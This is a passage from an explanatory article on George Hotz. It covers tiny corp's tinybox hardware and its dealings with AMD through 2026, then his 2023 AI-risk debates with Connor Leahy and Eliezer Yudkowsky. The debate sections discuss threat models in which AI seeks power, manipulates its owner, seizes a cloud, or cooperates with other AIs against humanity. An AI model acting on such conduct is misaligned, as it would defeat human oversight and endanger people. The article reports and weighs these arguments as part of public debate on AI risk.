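This proved harder than he expected. In early March 2024, driver faults were still making the tinybox unreliable, and tiny corp publicly considered switching to Nvidia or Intel. Tyson writes in *Tiny Corp decides to make both AMD and Nvidia versions* that Hotz complained to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, on social media. She replied, "Team is on it."

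Later that month tiny corp found an obscure debugging tool for AMD's GPUs and decided to sell both versions. TechPowerUp quoted its advice to customers: "If you like to tinker and feel pain, buy red." The red box's driver still sometimes crashed. Tom's Hardware later reported that AMD had helped to fix the problems, but tiny corp still rated the red box's driver "Mediocre" and the green one's "Great" in its specifications. By April 2026, it had raised the red rating to "Good".

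comma.ai didn't wait for AMD to catch up. In January 2025, the month he wrote that it was scaling up its training compute, Hotz said that it was buying Nvidia hardware. This was awkward, because his 2023 post had named comma.ai as a future customer for tiny corp's computers. It suggests that AMD machines running tinygrad weren't yet good enough for comma.ai's training, even with the same founder behind both companies. But it doesn't show that he had abandoned the plan. comma.ai needed the compute straight away, and tiny corp was selling Nvidia machines itself.

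Relations with AMD then improved. By December 2025, AMD was paying tiny corp to get its MI350X, a data-centre chip, into the MLPerf benchmark by training Llama 405B, a large language model. Hotz said the two companies had negotiated the contract mostly in public on Twitter. By then, tiny corp had its own AMD drivers and was removing the last outside software that tinygrad needed to run AMD's GPUs.

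By late October 2026, customers couldn't order a tinybox with Nvidia GPUs, as Amir (2026) reported in *You can't currently order a Tinybox with Nvidia GPUs*. That may have more to do with supply than with any success of AMD's software.

### The company in 2026

tiny corp had six people at the end of 2025, according to Hotz's anniversary post, written as geohot (2025) in *Five years of tinygrad*. They hold one meeting a week and do almost everything else in public, on GitHub and the chat service Discord. There are no job interviews. Applicants have to contribute code to tinygrad first, and the company pays cash bounties for certain improvements, which lets both sides see whether they suit each other. It may ban newcomers who submit code that looks AI-written.

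Computer sales alone probably don't pay for much of this. TechPowerUp reported that in early 2024 the parts for a $15,000 tinybox cost about $10,000. If the margin is still about a third, $2 million in annual sales leaves less than $700,000 for salaries and everything else, so the AMD contract and investors' money probably matter a great deal.

tinygrad itself has grown far beyond its original limit. An early description, tinygrad's *You like pytorch?*, promised that the code would "always be below 1000 lines" and that the developers would undo changes if it wasn't. tinygrad's notes for version 0.5.0 called 2,223 lines "upsetting". Version 0.8.0 had 4,981, just under a new limit of 5,000, and by December 2025 there were 18,935, not counting tests. Hotz expects to finish at about 20,000. The promise clearly failed, but the later code also does more, including work that tinygrad once left to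 other companies' compilers and drivers. Hotz says that the usual software for running a language model adds up to millions of lines.

It's less clear whether tinygrad is faster than PyTorch. Hotz wrote in December 2025 that it was faster "on many workloads", but gave no measurements. In April 2026 the company's homepage said that it wasn't yet faster for most uses, which is compatible with his claim. tiny corp has said that tinygrad will leave its test phase when it can reproduce a set of research papers twice as fast as PyTorch on one Nvidia GPU. As of November 2026, tinygrad hadn't reached version 1.0.

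The company has expanded its range of computers. In April it refused all customisation, to keep prices low, but by November its shop page, tinygrad's *the new tinybox*, let buyers choose their own parts. A machine with four refurbished AMD MI300X data-centre chips sold out in three days at $60,000, and tiny corp then raised the price by $29,000, according to Amir's *Tiny Corp's refurbished MI300X tinybox packs 768GB of HBM* (2026). When critics objected to the price of an $11,000 model in October, a spokesperson invited them to compete, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Tinybox pairs an older 32-core EPYC processor with DDR4 memory*.

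Some of tiny corp's performance claims deserve caution. The company says its $30,000 Red Kimi can run Kimi K3, a very large Chinese language model, at 40 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. TechRadar's *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but* found the figure hard to explain. The machine's GPUs can hold only about 8% of the model, and the rest sits on slower solid-state drives. Each token requires at least 55 gigabytes of the model's data, and the drives can supply 238 gigabytes a second, enough for about four tokens. The machine could reach 40 only if its GPUs held nearly all the data each token needs, or if the company used a compressed model or some other shortcut. tiny corp hasn't published its method, and nobody outside the company had tested the claim when TechRadar reported it in early November.

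Hotz's largest plan would take tiny corp beyond selling computers. According to TBPN Digest's *Recursive self-improvement is the new AGI* (2026), a summary of a March broadcast, he was seeking $20 million at a $200 million valuation. He wanted to buy a building in Oregon with cheap electricity, fill it with about 3,000 AMD GPUs and charge customers for running AI models on them. He hoped to earn $600,000 a month from this, plus $100,000 from renting space to comma.ai. It's unclear whether he raised the money.

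In his original pitch, Hotz was willing to run computers for customers only if they could also buy the machines. The tinybox manual still includes the line "this petaflop is your petaflop". If the Oregon plan goes ahead, many of tiny corp's customers will rent computing power rather than own the hardware.

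## Why does Hotz reject AI doom, and how did Leahy and Yudkowsky answer him?

Hotz expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, and he thinks it could wreck society. But he rejects the idea that AI will turn on humanity of its own accord. He is more afraid of the people who will control it, so he wants as many others as possible to have it too. That is why tiny corp tries to make compute cheap.

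People who expect AI doom usually doubt that anyone will work out in time how to make an AI system pursue the goals and values people intend, a problem called alignment. Many also fear a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within days, weeks or months, leaving little time to correct mistakes.

In August 2023, Hotz debated two people who take the danger of AI doom seriously. Connor Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, a group that released open-source language models, and was running Conjecture, an AI safety company. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has written about the danger since the early 2000s. Earlier in 2023, he had defended his call to halt AI development in a four-hour interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*.

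### What Hotz concedes

Hotz knew the case for doom well. He told Leahy that he had moved to Berkeley in 2014, turned up at MIRI's office and announced he was there to join its "cult". He came to think its members understood little about politics, but he kept many of their premises. He expects machines to overtake us because computers improve quickly while people barely change, and he thinks nobody could contain an AI smarter than us. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent agent can have almost any goal, and he agreed that AI could improve itself.

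Hotz at first doubted that AI would seek power. He argued that people want power because evolution made them fight to survive, and AI has no such history. Leahy replied that a chess program built only to win will still value a queen above a pawn, because a queen can do more, and that energy, money and staying alive are similarly useful for almost any goal. Hotz then conceded the point, calling power-seeking "inevitable in an optimizer", meaning a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal.

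That left them to argue about how fast AI will improve, whether AIs would act together against people, and who should hold the technology.

### What he fears instead

In June 2023, Lex Fridman asked Hotz whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would almost surely kill everyone. "Yes, but maybe for a different reason," Hotz answered, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*. He thought people would most likely amuse themselves to death. AI would generate a video feed so absorbing that they forgot to eat, or they might just stop having children.

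Hotz also worried that people would use AI as a weapon. He thinks nuclear weapons are hard to use for any practical purpose because they leave a country in ruins, which is rarely what an attacker wants. AI, in his view, would let people manipulate and dominate each other without destroying what they were fighting over. In the debate with Leahy, he also raised concerns about floods of targeted spam, propaganda and a government with sole control of advanced AI.

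Later in the Fridman interview, Hotz softened his answer. He said AI would kill "everything we call society today", but probably not the species. Some people would survive and rebuild, perhaps with a religious taboo against making chips. The AIs might die out first, because they depend on chip factories, which depend on most of the world economy. Living things can reproduce without either. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would destroy civilisation early on, but an AI that planned ahead could wait until robots could run the factories.

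### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Hotz opened the debate with Leahy, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, by describing a chicken farm, where the farmer rules the chickens because he is more intelligent. Hotz said he wasn't afraid of living among superintelligences, only of a small group having one when he did not. If everyone had one, he argued, the superintelligences would hold each other back. For example, an AI a hundred times smarter than anything else could take over all of Microsoft's Azure cloud, but it would fail if Azure had an equally capable AI checking its security.

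Leahy expected that, without a solution to alignment, superintelligences would fight or trade with each other and ignore people. Horses did badly once we stopped needing them for transport, and competition between car makers didn't help them. Hotz answered that AIs would be as inconsistent as people and would pull society in every direction, so they would never agree on a plan to wipe us out. This doesn't refute Leahy's point, because AIs with different plans could still all disregard humans. A balance of power among AIs would protect people only if at least some of the powerful ones cared about people.

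Hotz was inconsistent on whether anyone can build such an AI. At one point he said alignment was easy, since an AI you develop and run on your own computer will be on your side. Leahy asked whether he could modify Llama 65B, a language model anyone can download, so that no user could trick it into breaking its rules. Hotz said no, but he called that a security failure rather than an alignment failure. Later he said he didn't believe in alignment at all, arguing that nobody can say which values an AI should have and that a weaker mind can't control a stronger one.

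Leahy then asked why a power-seeking AI wouldn't manipulate its owner. Hotz admitted he couldn't stop it. He would treat it as a friend, promise it freedom and hope for the best, and he thought an AI was more likely to kill people who tried to restrain it. Leahy respected the consistency of Hotz's position but expected an AI to be indifferent to kindness unless someone had worked out how to make it care. He thought this was a hard technical problem that talented people might solve in about ten years, if they had that long.

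### Open release and limits on compute

Leahy asked what Hotz would do if the two of them discovered a dangerously powerful algorithm that ran on a tinybox. Hotz said he would post it on GitHub. He doubted that any single discovery could bring a millionfold advantage, and thought a tenfold advantage wouldn't upset the balance of power for long. He expected the government to seize the algorithm if they kept it secret.

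Leahy pointed out that a few people openly want AI to replace humanity, and they would get the algorithm too. Hotz accepted this, but said that terrorists use the encrypted messaging app Signal and it is still good for the world. Leahy answered that this depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. He imagined a device, built from kitchen tools, that would destroy the universe. In that case, Hotz said, "we're dead no matter what", and he would rather die than live under the tyranny needed to prevent it.

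This is the weakest part of Hotz's argument, because he assumed that prevention must be either total or useless. A policy that kept a weapon out of most hands for 20 years would give people that long to find a defence. Leahy also thought large groups could agree on such limits without tyranny. He called coordination a technology that people have improved for centuries, while Hotz attributed modern peace to propaganda and fear of the FBI.

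Leahy and Hotz came surprisingly close on compute. Leahy wanted a temporary cap on the compute used to train any one system, at around the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4. Hotz thought this far too low and preferred to limit each organisation's share. He said no organisation should control 51% of the world's compute, and perhaps none should have more than 20%. A limit on shares would stop one company from dominating the rest but, unlike a cap on training, would allow every company to build something dangerous at the same time. Leahy added that more than a hundred organisations already had enough compute to do catastrophic harm if they found the right software.

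Hotz opposed a pause because the world is already dangerous without advanced AI. He compared AI to a driving device that causes one accident but prevents five. The argument has some merit, and Leahy agreed that the existing risk was high. But the comparison requires estimates of both the harm AI would cause and the harm it would prevent, and nobody has them. Even openpilot's record is too limited to establish such a ratio for driving.

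### Does it matter how fast AI improves?

Hotz debated Yudkowsky on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 15 August 2023. Hotz said that AI could not shut itself in a server farm, improve itself overnight and kill everyone with microscopic diamond machines, a scenario Yudkowsky has described. He said the claim that it could was extraordinary and needed extraordinary evidence.

Yudkowsky replied that his argument required only a large enough gap between AI and humanity, whether it opened overnight or over a longer time. Hotz partly agreed. When they discussed aliens arriving on Earth, he accepted that minds billions of times smarter than humanity would mean trouble. Yudkowsky gave unknown aliens about a 5% chance of being nice.

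Hotz thought the timing of superintelligence mattered a great deal. According to Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), a machine-generated summary, he predicted that it would arrive after his lifetime. Yudkowsky thought the timing was unpredictable and a distraction from whether we would survive. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's commentary, agrees with Hotz that timing is important but complains that he treated ignorance of the date as evidence that it was decades away.

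A slow takeoff would give people warnings before a superintelligence arrived, though it wouldn't make the superintelligence any friendlier. In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, Miessler (2023) imagined someone using an AI agent to hire a swarm of drones for an assassination, after which governments would rush to pass new laws. He still thought Yudkowsky was probably right, but saw such early disasters as the best reason for hope.

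### Counting in brains

Hotz often measures AI against human brains. He told Fridman that a video feed with a hundred humanities' worth of intelligence behind it would be impossible to resist. He told Leahy that AI would get scary when one training run could use a whole humanity's compute in 24 hours, and that GPT-4 was equal to a few humans at most.

Hotz's estimate of 20 petaflops per brain, from his plans for tiny corp, shows how far away he placed the danger. At that rate, one brain would need about 32 years to perform the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations that outside estimates give for GPT-4's training. Eight billion brains would perform about 1.4 × 10³¹ calculations in a day, some 700,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took. That counts only the people alive now, while Hotz spoke of matching all of human history.

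The comparison is a poor guide to danger, though it is useful for judging when machines will have as much raw computing power as people. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, as Leahy pointed out, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Developers can also run as many copies of a trained model as their computers allow. And an AI that was good enough at something like designing viruses could do great harm without outthinking all of humanity.

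Hotz also argued that there was little room to improve on the brain's efficiency. He told Yudkowsky that it was within about a factor of ten of the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. But his own estimate of the brain's computing power, 20 petaflops, implies otherwise. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so each calculation would use about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, roughly 340,000 times the limit for one bit. Even if each calculation erased 100 bits, the brain would use more than 3,000 times the minimum. A data centre can also draw millions of times as much power as a brain.

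### Could AIs trust one another?

Late in the debate, Hotz said they had reached the crux. He argued that AIs could never reliably cooperate, so they couldn't unite against humanity. He based this on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, higher scores are better:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
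|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A scores more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Hotz expected superintelligences to be stuck in this position forever, and he was glad of it. Yudkowsky replied that they would have every reason to look for a way out and would be clever enough to find one.

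Researchers know of one theoretical way out. Suppose each player is a computer program that can read the other's code. One rule is to cooperate only with exact copies of yourself, but then even a trivial difference between the programs would prevent cooperation. In 2014 Yudkowsky and five colleagues studied a more flexible rule, which is to cooperate if you can prove that the other program will cooperate with you. They used Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, to show that two programs following this rule do cooperate, even though the rule looks circular. Andrew Critch later extended the idea to programs with limited computing time.

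An AI can't easily know which code another AI is running, because the other could show it a trustworthy program and run a different one. Some chips can certify the software running on them, but that only helps if the AI trusts the chip's maker. Hotz raised a further problem the next day in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), where he predicted that AIs would always be "inscrutable weight matrices", the huge grids of numbers inside neural networks, and not formal systems. Even if an AI had the other's actual weights, it might be unable to prove what the other would do.

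Hotz is probably right that nobody could use these proofs on today's neural networks, but AIs might not need them. They could hand a negotiation to short, readable programs, although each side would still need a reason to honour the result. They would also usually deal with each other more than once. Suppose two AIs cooperate until one defects, and then never cooperate again. With the scores above, defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is better if each round is more likely than not to be followed by another. People cooperate for similar reasons without reading each other's minds. Many AIs are also copies of a few models, and copies may find it easier to predict each other than strangers would.

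Even if Hotz were right that AIs would betray each other, that wouldn't help humanity much. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out that such AIs would have no particular reason to be kind to people. We might not survive as bystanders in a permanent war between superintelligences.

### How viewers judged the debates

Miessler thought Hotz lost to Yudkowsky, mainly because it was hard to tell what he was arguing. His larger complaint was with the format, because neither man would pick one disagreement, hear the reply and decide whether it was settled before moving on, so they restated their positions dozens of times. But Hotz was delighted that they had found an "empirical point of disagreement" in the prisoner's dilemma. Miessler has the better case, because resolving that disagreement wouldn't settle whether AI will kill us.

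The other viewer criticised both men, saying that Hotz seemed to move from the possibility that things will go well to the certainty that they will, and that Yudkowsky didn't argue with much skill either. Hotz persuaded some people. One viewer who had expected human-level AI within one to three years moved the estimate closer to ten years after watching.

### What has happened since

AI has improved much faster than Hotz's timeline suggested. METR, a research group, measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. GPT-4, the leading model when the debates took place, scores about five minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.5 hours in February 2026, and newer models have scored higher. This rise took three years, so Hotz has so far been right that AI would not leap ahead overnight. But AI now writes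 most of the code at leading labs, so AI has begun improving AI.

One of Hotz's reasons for calm has also weakened. He told Leahy that language models didn't scare him because they learned from human writing. He would worry about a system as good as GPT-4 that had learned by trial and error without human examples, as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero did. The two men agreed that combining the approaches would be a reason to stop. Developers now routinely take a model trained on human text and train it further by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Unlike MuZero, these models still start from human writing, but this training is a large step in the direction that worried both men.

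Hotz's prediction that power would stay spread out has held up better. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by some months. In June 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that developers have only a few months to earn back much of a new frontier model's cost before competitors catch up. Ball was objecting to US government limits on who could use the newest models, similar to what Hotz had feared in 2023.

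This also helps Leahy's case. If open models are only months behind, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will soon be available to everyone, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The spread of power is also less secure than it looks, because only a few companies can afford to train these models, and they could stop releasing them.

### Has Hotz changed his mind?

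Hotz's emphasis has changed more than his position. In March 2026 he made fun of the panic over AI in a blog post. Weekly Digest's *Every minute you aren't running 69 agents, you are falling behind* (2026) describes the post as a practical, contrarian take on the hype. He advised readers to create more value than they consume and not to worry about the returns.

That June he went further in *The Doom Justifies the Valuation* (2026), arguing that AI companies need frightening stories to support their share prices. He asked for a version of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, that described the bubble unwinding instead. The companies do have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but that doesn't settle whether the argument for doom is true. Warnings can also cost them money by inviting the kind of restrictions Ball complained about, and Yudkowsky was making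 the argument long before these companies existed.

In July, Hotz ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on his own Linux machine and got useful programming work out of it, according to *Geohot on LLMs* (Galstian, 2026). He concluded that the productivity gains were real but limited. He still expected AI to create a great deal of value, but doubted that the leading labs would capture it. In 2023 he had feared that a few organisations would control AI, but three years later he thought they wouldn't be able to keep it to themselves.
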